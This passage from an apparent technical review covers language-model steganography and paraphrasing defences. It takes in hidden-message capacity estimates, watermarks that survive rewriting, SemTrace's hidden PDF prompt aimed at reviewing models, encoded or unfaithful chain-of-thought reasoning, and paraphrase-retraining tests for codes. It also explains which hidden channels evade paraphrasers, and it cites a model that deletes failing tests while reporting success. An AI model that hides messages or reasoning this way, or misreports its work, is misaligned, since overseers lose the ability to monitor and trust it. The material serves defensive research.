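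Roger and Greenblatt left out attacks on the paraphraser because a developer could train it to resist them, but their own paraphraser had no such training, only a prompt. The figure of 3 bits per kilobyte is therefore for the best schemes the two researchers could build without attacking the paraphraser. They acknowledged that more advanced models might find better schemes, perhaps by using features of language that people find hard to describe. Dimgba and Williams cite later work in which models trained with a paraphraser sometimes still got hidden information past it.

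### From decoding rates to bits

Roger and Greenblatt estimated capacity from f, the share of messages that the decoder recovered perfectly. For messages of n bits, their formula is

C = n − f · log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) · log₂[(2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f)]

The formula subtracts the uncertainty that remains after decoding from the n bits that went in. The decoder's output is right with probability f. When it is wrong, the formula treats the other 2ⁿ − 1 possible messages as equally likely. C equals n if the decoder is always right and zero if it only guesses, since f is then 1/2ⁿ. For long messages, C is close to f times n.

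Shportko (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4, in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*. The model rewrote sentences so that the associations of the words in each one pointed to one of eight values, or 3 bits per sentence. A separate model recovered the right value for 95.7% of the sentences before a paraphrase and 54.8% after it, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

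With n = 3 and f = 0.957, the formula gives

C = 3 − 0.061 − 0.316 ≈ 2.62 bits per sentence

and with f = 0.548 it gives

C = 3 − 0.476 − 1.787 ≈ 0.74 bits per sentence

The decoding rate fell by less than half, but the capacity fell by 72%. Capacity fell more because each wrong value loses its own 3 bits and also makes the correct values less useful, since the receiver can't tell which ones are wrong.

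The true capacity after paraphrasing was probably somewhat higher than 0.74 bits. Roger and Greenblatt note that their formula underestimates capacity when a wrongly decoded message still contains some information. In Shportko's experiment, the errors were uneven because the paraphrased sentences decoded disproportionately often to one particular value.

Shportko also reports capacities of about 39 bits per kilobyte before paraphrasing and 14 after. He combined the number of bits hidden in a kilobyte with the decoding rate for a single sentence, but the formula needs both figures for the same unit. A receiver who decodes one sentence correctly 95.7% of the time will decode a whole kilobyte without error much less often. The capacities per sentence avoid this problem. At 100 to 150 characters per sentence, 0.74 bits per sentence is about 5 to 7 bits per kilobyte, roughly twice Roger and Greenblatt's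 figure.

Two things probably helped this message survive better than most of theirs. It depended on what its words brought to mind, so a paraphraser could change the words and still preserve it. Models from the same family also encoded, paraphrased and decoded it, which Shportko lists as a limitation. The paraphraser might have replaced one suggestive word with another that suggested the same thing, if its associations resembled the encoder's.

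### What 3 bits per kilobyte allows

A model might, for example, try to leak a 128-bit encryption key. At 3 bits per kilobyte, it would need at least 128 / 3 ≈ 43 kilobytes of text, or about 7,000 English words. That is more than forty answers of the length Roger and Greenblatt studied. In practice the model would need more text, because correcting errors takes extra bits and a short message can't use the full capacity of a noisy channel.

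This severely limits how much a sender can hide in a single conversation, but a paraphraser can't be relied on to block a signal of only a few bits. Three bits are enough to select one of eight actions that the sender and receiver have agreed on in advance, and one bit is enough for "now" or "not yet."

The total also grows with the amount of text. A service that sends a million one-kilobyte answers a day could leak up to 3 million bits (375 kilobytes) a day to someone able to collect them all. An operator therefore needs to know both how many hidden bits each answer can carry and how much of the output any one reader can collect.

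### Whether a hidden message makes a text more complex

Shportko tries to prove that hidden messages always leave a measurable trace, which would let the operator look for whatever the paraphraser had failed to remove. He uses Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the length of the shortest program that prints x. A page filled with the letter "a" has very low complexity, while a page of random letters has a complexity close to its own length. K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x given y as input.

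Let M₁ be an ordinary text, P the payload and M₂ a text that has the same meaning as M₁ but carries P. If n is the combined length of the two texts, Shportko's theorem is

K(M₂) ≥ K(M₁) + K(P) − O(log n)

where O(log n) is a correction that grows very slowly with n. A hidden key of 10,000 random bits, for example, would make the text more complex by nearly 10,000 bits.

The problem is that any two texts have "the same meaning" under Shportko's definition. The definition requires a description S from which each text can be printed with only a constant number of extra bits: K(M₁ | S) = O(1) and K(M₂ | S) = O(1). S could be both texts, one after the other, and a short program could then print either one. An encoder could therefore throw away M₁ and output only the payload. It would meet all of Shportko's conditions, but the complexity of its output would be K(P), without the K(M₁) that the theorem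 requires.

The proof gets around this with an unjustified assumption. Because a short program can get from S to M₂, Shportko assumes that one can also get from M₂ back to S. But a shelf number is enough to find one book in a library, while rebuilding the library from that book would take far more information.

If we grant the assumption anyway, a short program must also be able to compute S from M₁, because the definition treats the two texts alike. It can then compute M₂ from S, and the payload from M₂, so anyone who has the ordinary text M₁ can compute the payload with only a constant number of extra bits. But Shportko also assumes that the payload is independent of the ordinary text, so those extra bits must account for all of the payload. The payload can then have only constant complexity, however long the text is, and for a payload that small the correction term is larger than the increase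 the theorem was supposed to guarantee.

The bound does hold if a reader can recover both the payload and the exact original text from M₂, since M₂ must then contain the information in both. This could apply to a reversible mark in a file, but not to a model that hides a message as it writes, because there is no original text to recover.

Anderson and Petitcolas used entropy to make a similar argument in 1998. If a sender adds random-looking bits to a text and changes nothing else, the entropy of the bits is added to that of the text. But they also pointed out that the sender could first remove some of the text's existing randomness and put the hidden bits in its place. Language models are well suited to this because they normally choose many of their words at random. A message that replaces those random choices need not make the text more complex than usual. This is why perfectly secure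 schemes are possible in Cachin's sense, and Shportko acknowledges that they exist for some kinds of source.

Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Shportko tested his prediction with a substitute, the Binoculars score, which was designed to detect AI-written text. It compares how well two related language models predict a text. Across 300 samples, the score averaged 1.65 for texts with hidden messages and 1.34 for their paraphrases. A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 10⁻⁶).

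However, he didn't compare the texts with the ordinary sentences they came from. Paraphrasing by a language model may make any text more predictable, whether or not it contains a hidden message. Scores for paraphrases of the ordinary sentences would have helped separate the two effects. The score would also make a poor detector as it stands, since it didn't fall in more than a third of the pairs.

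### When the warden has to keep the meaning

Other theoretical results concern wardens who can make only limited changes. The most encouraging for defenders comes from *A square-root law for active wardens* (Li and Craver, 2011), which considers a sender and receiver who share no secret key, for example because they are trying to exchange one. The number of errors the warden must introduce to break their channel grows no faster than the square root of the text's length. If the text becomes 100 times longer, the warden needs at most about 10 times as many errors, so the share of the text he has to change falls by a factor of 10. Spreading a message over a longer text therefore makes it easier to destroy. The law holds even for a message of fixed length and for a warden who adds noise at random.

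The law does not hold if the sender and receiver already share a key. Two copies of the same language model share all their parameters, which might serve as a key or at least make it easier to agree on one. The law may therefore be more useful against two unrelated systems trying to make contact than against a model sending messages to itself.

Hopper and colleagues proved that a sender and receiver who share a key can get a message past any warden whose changes are limited enough. For any altered text, there is some probability that a fresh, independent text from the same source could have been altered into the same result. The highest value this probability can take is δ. If the warden may replace anything with anything, δ is 1 and no message gets through. If δ is less than 1, the sender can repeat each bit k times, which reduces the chance of losing it to at most about δᵏ. At δ = 0.9,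 44 repetitions bring this below 1%.

They describe the construction in their proof as impractical. It also assumes that the sender and receiver know the limits on the warden's changes and can produce exactly the texts an ordinary source would. But a paraphraser that must preserve meaning is limited in much the same way as the warden. If someone asks for the capital of France, nearly every independent answer has the same meaning, so a paraphraser could turn any of them into the same sentence, and δ is close to 1. If someone asks for a short story, two independent answers will almost never have the same plot. A faithful paraphraser has to keep the plot, so the choice of plot can carry a message.

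## Signals carried by the meaning of the text

A model can hide a message in any choice about what to say, such as a story's plot, which example to give, or which of several true facts to mention. A better paraphraser would not remove such a message, because removing it requires changing the content.

### Splitting the entropy of an answer

Huo and Xiang (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication*, use a simple model of synonyms. Every meaning has its own class of wordings, and no wording belongs to two classes. If S is the meaning of an answer and W is its exact wording, then anyone who knows W also knows S, and the entropy of the answer splits into two parts:

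H(W) = H(S) + H(W | S)

H(S) is the uncertainty about the meaning of the generator's text, and H(W | S) is the uncertainty about its wording once the meaning is known. A perfect paraphraser keeps S and ignores the old wording, drawing a new one at random from those with the same meaning. The new text then depends on the hidden message only through S. By the data-processing inequality, a receiver can recover at most H(S) bits on average, and the paraphraser cannot lower this limit while preserving S.

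Suppose a user asks for an explanation of compound interest. Eight illustrations would serve equally well, and the generator could word each in 2²⁰ equally likely ways, which makes 2²³ possible answers, or 23 bits of entropy. The paraphraser randomises the 20 bits of wording, but the 3 bits that identify the illustration reach the user intact. (These 3 bits are unrelated to the 3 bits per kilobyte that Roger and Greenblatt measured.) As with word choice, the generator can use a random-looking message to select the illustration instead of selecting it at random, and a monitor would have nothing to detect.

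The choices are rarely so even. If the generator normally uses one illustration half the time and divides the other half equally among the remaining seven, H(S) falls to about 2.4 bits. That is the most a sender can convey on average while keeping its answers ordinary. It can still send 3 bits by using all eight illustrations equally often, at the risk of looking odd.

Meaning and wording are also harder to separate in real prose than in the model. Five points whose order doesn't matter can be arranged in 120 ways, so their order can carry another 6.9 bits. Those bits get through if the rewriter keeps the order; shuffling the points would remove them but might make the answer clumsier. H(S) therefore depends partly on what the rewriter treats as meaning, and it is larger for a cautious rewriter that keeps almost everything.

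A message hidden in the meaning of a text survives rewriting. But Huo and Xiang prove that, in a like-for-like comparison, hiding a message in the meaning gives no more capacity than hiding it in the exact wording, because there are never more meanings than wordings.

### Supraliminal channels

People who hid messages in pictures reached a similar idea in the 1990s. *On Public-Key Steganography in the Presence of an Active Warden* (Craver, 1998) considers a sender and receiver who have not agreed on a secret key. Its scheme relies on a "supraliminal function", which reads a short message from features of the picture that the warden will not alter. *Protocols for data hiding in pseudo-random state* (Craver, Li and Yu) later gave the subject of an image as an example of such a feature. A photograph of a lighthouse still shows a lighthouse after a warden adds a great deal of noise to it.

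A supraliminal message is in plain view, unlike a subliminal one, which is too faint to notice. The warden sees the lighthouse as clearly as the receiver does but doesn't know that it stands for anything.

*Public key steganography* points out that Craver assumed the sender could produce a suitable cover for any message, and that he gave only heuristic arguments for his scheme's security. Craver, Li and Yu still described automatically producing natural-looking content as the main engineering problem. Language models have largely solved this problem for text, since they can write a plausible answer around almost any example or fact.

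### Keeping only the detail that users need

A warden can remove hidden messages more effectively if it doesn't have to preserve everything. In *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003) built a warden for a network firewall, when they knew of no published implementation. They introduced the term "minimal requisite fidelity" for a level of accuracy that is good enough for the users but too low for a hidden message to survive. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2001) described the same approach as sending all traffic through wardens that preserve the open communication and remove whatever is extraneous or ambiguous.

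This works well for network packets because a published standard defines what each part of a packet means. For example, the original TCP standard reserved several bits in every packet header for future use and required senders to set them to zero. A warden can reset those bits to zero, which erases any message in them without affecting programs that follow the standard. Fisk and colleagues concluded that a warden can completely eliminate certain hidden channels in data of this kind. Adding random noise, the usual defence for pictures, would break the packets.

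Pictures have no such standard, so the warden can only go by what people notice. Prose is in some ways harder than either. As with a packet, a small change can alter the meaning, since one word can reverse a sentence, but no document specifies which details the reader needs. For example, a beginner may need only one illustration of compound interest, whichever it is, while a teacher who is collecting illustrations cares only about which one the text uses.

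A rewriter can still apply the principle when it knows that the user is indifferent to a choice. In the example above, it could replace the generator's illustration with one of its own, chosen at random, and remove the last 3 bits without making the answer worse for the user. Restricting answers to a fixed format removes such choices in advance. But if the user asks which of eight treatments suits a patient best, the rewriter has to keep the generator's choice because it is the answer, so the generator controls those 3 bits.

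### Which watermarks survive rewriting

Watermarking research provides the best public evidence on how much hidden information the meaning of a text can carry, because researchers openly compete to make watermarks that survive paraphrasing. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model's owner puts into its text so that a detector with a secret key can recognise the text later. Watermarking researchers treat the paraphraser as an attacker, but an operator who relies on a rewriter to destroy hidden signals needs the paraphraser to succeed.

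In *SemField*, Gumma, Majumdar and Poria (2026) compared fourteen watermarks, including two of their own. Older schemes such as KGW and Google's SynthID favour certain words, while others favour certain meanings. In those that favour meanings, the model drafts several possible next sentences, software turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a secret key determines which sentence the model keeps. The table shows the share of watermarked news texts from Qwen3-1.7B that each detector caught when set to raise false alarms on 1% of unmarked texts. SemField-PL is the stronger of the two new schemes on this model.

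| Watermark | What carries the mark | No rewriting | Each sentence rewritten | Whole text rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KGW | Choice of words | 99.6% | 80.4% | 10.6% |
| SynthID | Choice of words | 99.8% | 59.2% | 11.2% |
| SemStamp | Each sentence's meaning, given the sentence before | 98.2% | 72.4% | 8.8% |
| SAMark | Each sentence's meaning, taken alone | 86.2% | 81.9% | 60.2% |
| SemField-PL | Combined meaning of all the sentences | 99.6% | 94.6% | 76.0% |

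The rewriter in the last column was Qwen3.8-27B, about sixteen times the size of the model that wrote the texts. Its instructions were to keep the meaning and avoid the original words and phrases where possible. It removed nearly all the marks carried by word choice, but three quarters of the SemField-PL marks survived. The rewriter followed its instructions, so lack of ability does not explain why those marks survived.

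At these rates, if a sender marked half of its texts at random, the detector's verdict on a fully rewritten text would convey about 0.52 bits with SemField-PL and 0.04 bits with KGW, the older scheme. Half a bit per text is very little, but it is more than ten times as much as with KGW.

SemStamp did no better than KGW against the full rewrite, although its marks are in the meaning. *AliMark* (2026) offers an explanation. In schemes like SemStamp, the preceding sentence determines which meanings count as marked. When a paraphraser merges two sentences or splits one, the detector can no longer tell which meanings should count, and the errors accumulate. SemField adds up the sentences' meanings, so reordering intact sentences has no effect on its score. With 80% of the sentences deleted, SemField-PL's detector still caught 79% to 84% of the texts, depending on the model. Shortening an answer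 is therefore a weak defence against a mark of this kind. Mixing in unrelated sentences until they made up 80% of the text cut detection to between 21% and 29%, but few users would accept the result.

Other groups report the same pattern. In *PASA* (2026), paraphrasing sharply weakened word-based marks, while a meaning-based one remained detectable. *DenMark* (2026) tested a meaning-based mark for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word. After GPT-4o-mini rewrote, compressed, expanded or paraphrased the texts, the detector still caught 80% of them on average at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 44% for the best earlier scheme.

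Some tasks leave little room for signals carried by meaning. In translation, the source text fixes nearly all of the meaning, so H(S) is small. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* (2026) found that SemStamp performed poorly on such tasks even without any rewriting. In its preliminary tests, paraphrasing also often damaged the quality of the outputs. A rewriter therefore has less signal to remove on these tasks and is more likely to make the text worse.

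### Longer messages in watermarks

The marks in the table only show whether a text came from a particular model. Multi-bit watermarks also carry a message, such as a user's ID or the time of writing. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2026) tested messages of up to 64 bits in *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once*. They criticise earlier work for assuming that the decoder already knows that a text contains a message, which makes recovery look easier than it would be in practice. But a hidden receiver might well know this, so the assumption may be the right one for a defender to make.

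Most long messages hidden in word choice do not survive a strong paraphrase. *MirrorMark* (2026) compared several schemes that put 36 bits into 400 tokens (words or word fragments). After paraphrasing, the decoders got 51% to 62% of the bits right, compared with 50% for guessing. If the errors fall evenly and independently, 62% accuracy on 36 bits amounts to about 1.6 bits of information. *MirrorMark*'s own detector still often detected the mark's presence, which takes much less information than reading the message.

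*WeaveMark* (2026) reports a better result for the sender. Its method spreads a 16-bit message over 200 tokens with an error-correcting code, and the message was robust to paraphrasing by DIPPER, a 2023 model. If most of the 16 bits get through, the rate is several times Roger and Greenblatt's. But DIPPER changes text fairly lightly. In the tests by Gumma and colleagues, 45% of KGW marks on Qwen3-1.7B's texts were still detectable after DIPPER, compared with 11% after the full rewrite by a modern model. *WeaveMark* also reports that summarising the text, or translating it into another language and back, did far more damage to the message than cutting the text short or pasting parts of it into other text. Defenders should probably treat the result as a warning about weak paraphrasers.

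### SemTrace: a mark made of true facts

The clearest demonstration of a message in the content comes from peer review. *SemTrace* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) aims to help a conference find out whether a reviewer gave a confidential manuscript to a language model. The conference controls the manuscript but not the model, so it puts an invisible request in the PDF for any model that reads the file to mention certain facts from the paper in its review.

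The facts come in twelve pairs. Both facts in a pair are true, the paper supports both, and neither should affect the verdict. A secret code picks one fact from each pair. The designers prefer facts that ordinary reviews seldom mention, and they identify these by generating eight reviews of the unmarked manuscript. To check a review, a small language model determines which fact in each pair the text supports. If it finds neither or cannot tell, it leaves the pair blank. A review needs at least eight pairs filled in to count as marked.

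In the experiments, a Qwen model reviewed papers from two machine-learning conferences. Another model then paraphrased the reviews, either with neutral instructions or after being warned that the text might contain an unknown watermark. In the table, AUC is the probability that a marked review scores higher than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Conference and rewriting | AUC | Marked reviews detected | Readable pairs out of 12 |
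|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2023, none | 1.000 | 100% | 10.8 |
| ICML 2023, neutral | 0.880 | 68% | 9.1 |
| ICML 2023, warned | 0.990 | 98% | 10.2 |
| ICLR 2024, none | 0.990 | 98% | 10.8 |
| ICLR 2024, neutral | 0.960 | 92% | 9.5 |
| ICLR 2024, warned | 0.980 | 94% | 10.6 |

Unmarked reviews had fewer than two readable pairs on average. Readable pairs in paraphrased reviews matched the code at least 98% of the time. The paraphrasers blurred or dropped a few facts but almost never replaced one with its partner, as one would expect of a rewriter that tries to be accurate. The eight-pair minimum probably explains the drop to 68%, since an average of 9.1 readable pairs leaves many reviews close to that minimum.

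Oddly, the paraphraser was less effective when warned. The difference may come from the wording of the two prompts or from chance, and the paper calls its results preliminary. The reviews also followed a fixed layout with a place for each fact, which made the facts easier to find. Neither paraphraser had the manuscript or knew which facts mattered. The designers warn against reading the results as evidence of robustness to a well-informed opponent.

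SemTrace checks for one known code and was not built to carry arbitrary messages. But nine readable choices between equally suitable facts could carry up to about 9 bits. The reviews were 400 to 1,200 words long, so this is roughly 1 to 4 bits per kilobyte, close to the rate Roger and Greenblatt found. Even a perfect paraphraser would preserve these bits, though a better one might lower Roger and Greenblatt's figure. A check for harm or falsehood would not help either, because every marked sentence is true and relevant.

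### The proof that watermarks can be removed

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves a well-known theorem that seems to contradict all this. Under two assumptions, any watermark can be removed, including one in the meaning of the text. The remover needs neither the secret key nor any knowledge of how the watermark works.

The first assumption is that the remover can judge how good an answer to a given question is, up to the level of the model that wrote it. The second is that it can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that enough of these changes can turn any good answer into any other good answer.

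The remover makes a change, keeps it if the answer is at least as good as the original, and repeats. This is a random walk through the set of good answers. After enough steps, its position no longer depends on where it began, only on the kinds of change the remover makes. Those changes have no connection to the secret key, so the detector is no more likely to flag the final text than unmarked text. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of unmarked texts, and half of the remover's changes preserve quality, the basic theorem gives a success rate of about 45%. This is half the possible rate because that version covers only answers of at least median quality. Under a stronger form of the second assumption, the rate is close to 90%.

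The theorem is consistent with the survival of SemTrace's marks, because the walk preserves quality but need not preserve meaning. In Zhang and colleagues' essay example, the remover only has to produce another essay that would get the same grade. In the compound-interest example, the walk would move from one illustration to another and erase the 3 bits along with the 20.

In one experiment, a small model repeatedly replaced short stretches of watermarked text written by Llama 2 7B. The average detection score for the KGW watermark fell from 6.2 to 1.6, just below a common threshold for detection, and GPT-4 rated the results only slightly worse than the originals.

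*Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumptions on a larger scale with texts from Llama 3.1 70B. Across three watermarks and seven ways of changing the text, the walks removed the watermark 26% of the time on average. People judged about 60% of the texts without the watermark to be worse than the originals, which left a success rate of about 10%. The best automatic judge of quality had an F1 score of only 77% against human judgments, and its mistakes could accumulate over a long walk.

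Text altered by the walks could also still be traced to its original. Harel-Canada and colleagues took two answers to the same question, altered one of them up to a thousand times, and asked language models which answer the altered text came from. The models eventually identified the right original in all 4,555 tests. This test is stricter than necessary, since a text can lose its watermark and still resemble its original, but it shows that the walks were far from the fully mixed state that the proof relies on.

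### Where a weak rewriter falls short of the assumptions

In a rewriting pipeline, the rewriter acts as the remover. A small rewriter may be good enough at making changes. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the model that made the changes was far weaker than Llama 2 7B, and GPT-4 preferred Llama's text to text the weaker model wrote itself in all 40 comparisons.

To judge quality, Zhang and colleagues used a reward model, backed by GPT-3.5, which was more capable than the model whose text they were altering. A typical pipeline has no judge more capable than the generator, because the operator chose a weaker model as the rewriter. The rewriter may be able to judge whether a paragraph reads well but not whether a substituted argument is sound. Better models will not necessarily solve this, because the problem depends on the gap in ability between the rewriter and the generator. Today's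 small models probably judge text better than those that Harel-Canada and colleagues tested, but generators have improved as well.

A rewriter also makes only one pass, or perhaps a few, while a user waits. The walks by Harel-Canada and colleagues took 100 to 1,000 steps, and one of their methods needed 213 seconds per step.

An instruction to preserve meaning breaks the second assumption, however capable the rewriter is. Harel-Canada and colleagues suspect that good texts may form separate "islands," because a story like *Star Wars* could hardly turn into *The Lord of the Rings* by small steps without becoming a muddle on the way. When the rewriter must preserve meaning, the texts that share a meaning form an island. The compound-interest example has eight islands, each with 2²⁰ wordings. The rewriter can choose any wording on one island but cannot move to another, so the receiver always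 learns which meaning the generator chose.

Letting the rewriter change the meaning helps only if it can find another good answer. It can easily find a different example to illustrate compound interest, but this is much harder when the generator has picked four of the thirty findings in a technical paper, because a rewriter that sees only the draft has no access to the other twenty-six. If the rewriter also had the paper, it could make its own selection and break the signal, but the user would then be relying on a weak model to judge which findings matter.

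## Reasoning hidden in text, and reasoning never written down

The hidden messages described so far had an outside reader, such as an accomplice or a watermark detector. A model can also hide messages for itself. Today's strongest models usually write a long chain of thought before they answer, and each word can depend on all the words before it. A model could therefore put a coded note in one paragraph and use it ten paragraphs later, in reasoning that looks ordinary to anyone else. Researchers call this encoded reasoning, which is steganography where the sender and the receiver are the same model.

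### What a rewriter gets from the chain of thought

A rewriter that can read the chain of thought can check the draft against it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) explains that safety researchers look there for things the answer leaves out, which can expose deception. Suppose a draft says that a program passes all its tests, but the reasoning mentions that the model deleted the tests that failed. A rewriter with only the draft would polish a misleading claim, while one that also had the reasoning could correct it, provided the model had written that reasoning down in a form the rewriter could understand.

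A rewriter can also paraphrase the model's reasoning, and the effect depends on when it does so. The reasoning model never sees the output of Anthropic's summariser, so the summariser can keep a code from reaching the user but can't stop the model from using it. To stop the model from using a code, a paraphraser would have to rewrite each paragraph as soon as the model finished it and make the model continue from the new version. This would remove any code in the old wording before the model could read it.

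### Encoded, incomplete and oddly worded reasoning

A chain of thought can mislead its readers without containing a code. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Turpin and colleagues in which the examples in a prompt nudged a model toward a particular answer. The model gave that answer, but its chain of thought offered other reasons and never mentioned the nudge. A paraphraser can't correct this omission, because the text contains no hidden content to remove and no information about the nudge to recover.

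Other reasoning is strange but not known to hide anything. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a passage by OpenAI's o3 and can't tell whether its very unusual word choices are harmless or a code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes that model's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon. Neither observation is evidence of a code, because training can leave odd habits in a model's writing that serve no purpose, and a well-made code would look normal. Some researchers have another model judge whether reasoning looks suspicious or illegible, but this mostly measures how strange the text is.

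A capable rewriter can put jargon into plain words, but a less capable one may misunderstand the text and still rewrite it fluently. A reader who sees only the rewritten version would have no reason to doubt it.

### The paraphrase test in 2023

If a model stores useful information in its choice of words, changing the words should make its answers worse. If its accuracy stays the same, the wording probably carried nothing the model needed. Researchers have used this argument to test for encoded reasoning without finding or reading the code.

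Lanham and colleagues tested paraphrasing on a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. For each question, the model wrote 100 chains of thought, which averaged four sentences each. A language model paraphrased the opening of a chain, and the original model continued from there and answered. The paraphraser didn't see the question, so it had no reason to improve the argument. It paraphrased only the opening because the final sentences usually state the answer, and the original model would simply have repeated that answer if given a paraphrase of the whole chain.

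Accuracy was about the same with the paraphrased openings as with the originals on almost all the tasks. But on most of them, the reasoning had made little difference. It raised accuracy from 28% to 43% on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, but by less than five percentage points on six other tasks, and it lowered accuracy on the eighth. When the whole chain of thought adds one or two points, a code hidden in it can't be adding much, and its removal would be hard to notice, so most of the evidence against such a code comes from AQuA.

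A model that writes only four sentences also has little room or need for a code. Anthropic now thinks codes are most likely in models that are very powerful or trained with extremely large amounts of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). By today's standards, the 2023 model was not very powerful and was not trained with that much reinforcement learning.

### Retraining on paraphrased reasoning

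Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do*, adapted the test to a newer kind of model. He took 10,000 chains of thought in which an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had solved math problems correctly, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. He then trained two copies of the base model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet before it learned to reason at length), one on the original chains of thought and the other on the paraphrases. Training one model on another's output is called distillation.

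If the original wording contained a code that helped solve the problems, only the first copy could learn it. But the two copies scored almost the same on MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems. Scores were slightly worse with versions that Claude had paraphrased in separate pieces, in a less consistent style.

A reader of Roger's post on the Alignment Forum suggested a more direct test, which was to pause the model now and then, paraphrase what it had just written and let it continue from the paraphrase. Roger had already explored this and found that models are easily distracted. Asking Claude to divide its thoughts into labelled blocks, with no paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7%, so a drop after paraphrasing would be hard to interpret. The result also suggests that putting a paraphraser inside the reasoning loop might lower accuracy even if the model used no hidden code.

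Roger also trained models to leave the reasoning empty or to count from 1 to 3,000 before answering. Both did poorly, so the reasoning in the main experiment was helping the models answer. In another test, he deleted words at random from the training texts of a weaker base model. Deleting 5% of the words hurt its performance slightly and deleting 20% hurt it badly, but the drop was no larger with the original texts than with the paraphrases. If the originals contained a fragile code, the drop might be expected to be larger with them. Roger considers the evidence ambiguous because base models have trouble learning from any badly damaged text.

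His published examples also show that the paraphraser sometimes changed the meaning. In one problem, Claude correctly found that the cosecant of 330° is −2 and then decided to double-check. In the paraphrase, the check began with "This is wrong." The model trained on such paraphrases also came to reject correct steps of its own, yet its overall accuracy hardly fell. That is a little worrying for the test, because if false remarks in the reasoning hardly lower accuracy, losing a code that helps only a little might not lower it much either.

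### Later Claude models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a repeat of Roger's experiment with 11,000 mathematics transcripts. The new paraphraser, based on Claude Sonnet 4, copied long passages less often than Roger's. The two retrained models had very similar scores on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each problem.

The transcripts came from a version of Opus 4.6 that had not finished training. Anthropic argued that the released model would probably give the same result, because a code would emerge gradually and the earlier version had completed most of its reinforcement learning.

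Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported a similar result, using 9,000 transcripts and an internal mathematics benchmark. Neither the June card for Mythos 5 nor Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 has a section on this test. The June card does have a section on the broader question of how easily others can monitor the model's reasoning.

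From the results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information these models use from their reasoning on mathematics tasks. This conclusion goes further than the experiment, which shows that the useful information survived a paraphrase, because a code carried by the content of a text can survive a paraphrase too.

### When the paraphrase leaves the code in place

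Anwar and colleagues tested how much this matters by hiding codes in text and then paraphrasing it. They trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to write summaries of loan applications that secretly indicated whether the applicant was English or Welsh. The model also learned to accept or reject applications from the summaries alone. In this artificial dataset, nationality determined the right decision, while the financial details alone allowed only about 70% accuracy.

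They tried six codes. Two used formatting, two used wording or grammar, and two used what the summary said about the applicant. One paraphraser had a mild prompt adapted from Roger's, and the other had an aggressive prompt meant to disrupt every possible hidden signal. The table shows how often the model still made the right decision, with one figure for each code.

| Where the code was | No paraphrase | Mild paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
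|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100%, 100% | 100%, 96% | 61%, 74% |
| Wording or grammar | 100%, 100% | 84%, 50% | 38%, 52% |
| Meaning | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 95%, 100% |

The mild paraphraser removed only one of the six codes. If Roger's test had used these summaries, the model trained on the paraphrases could have learned the other five codes almost as well as the model trained on the originals. The two models' scores would have been close, so a tester might have concluded that the summaries contained no code.

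The aggressive paraphraser did much better against signals hidden in formatting and wording, but not against those hidden in meaning. The 38% may also overstate its success. On a balanced yes-or-no decision, a model that is right 38% of the time would be right 62% of the time if it reversed every answer, so the paraphrase may have partly inverted the signal instead of erasing it.

Aggressive paraphrasing also damaged the honest content. A model checked the paraphrases against the originals and flagged 16% of the aggressive ones and 3% of the mild ones for losing or changing something relevant. One paraphrase turned annual expenses into monthly expenses without changing the number, and another turned 12 years into "a decade and a half."

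To see whether such errors mattered, Anwar and colleagues paraphrased 2,000 summaries that contained no hidden code. Overall accuracy fell only from 69% to 66%, but accuracy on applications that deserved rejection fell from 67% to 59%, apparently because the paraphrases made negative information less clear. A tester who saw accuracy fall after an aggressive paraphrase could easily mistake this effect for evidence that the paraphrase had removed a hidden code.

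Retraining adds its own uncertainties. A base model might fail to learn a code from some 10,000 examples. Neither copy would then use the code, so both would score the same even if the original model relied on it. A tester could check for this by comparing both copies with the original model, but the copies might score lower for other reasons. The copies' scores might also differ when there is no code, if the paraphraser dropped useful steps or wrote in a style that is harder to learn.

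Roger acknowledged several of these problems. He added that a code could have helped the original model learn better methods, which both copies would then have learned from its readable reasoning.

The experiment by Anwar and colleagues shows that similar scores are weaker evidence against a code than they appear, especially if the code is in the text's meaning. None of this shows that the Claude models used a code, since Anwar and colleagues deliberately trained codes into their model and used a different paraphraser from Anthropic's.

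### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues propose testing for a hidden code by comparing how much the same text helps two models, rather than by comparing texts. If a chain of thought contains a code, it should help a model that knows the code (the receiver) more than a similar model that does not (the sentinel). For encoded reasoning, the receiver is the model that wrote the text.

The tester chooses a question whose answer is known and measures how well each model does with and without the text. Let X be the question, Z the text and U the best average score a model can achieve with the information in brackets. The text's usefulness to each model is

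I_rec = U_rec(X, Z) − U_rec(X)

I_sen = U_sen(X, Z) − U_sen(X)

The steganographic gap is the difference between the two, and the normalised gap expresses it as a share of the receiver's benefit:

Δ = I_rec − I_sen

Δ_norm = Δ / I_rec = 1 − I_sen / I_rec

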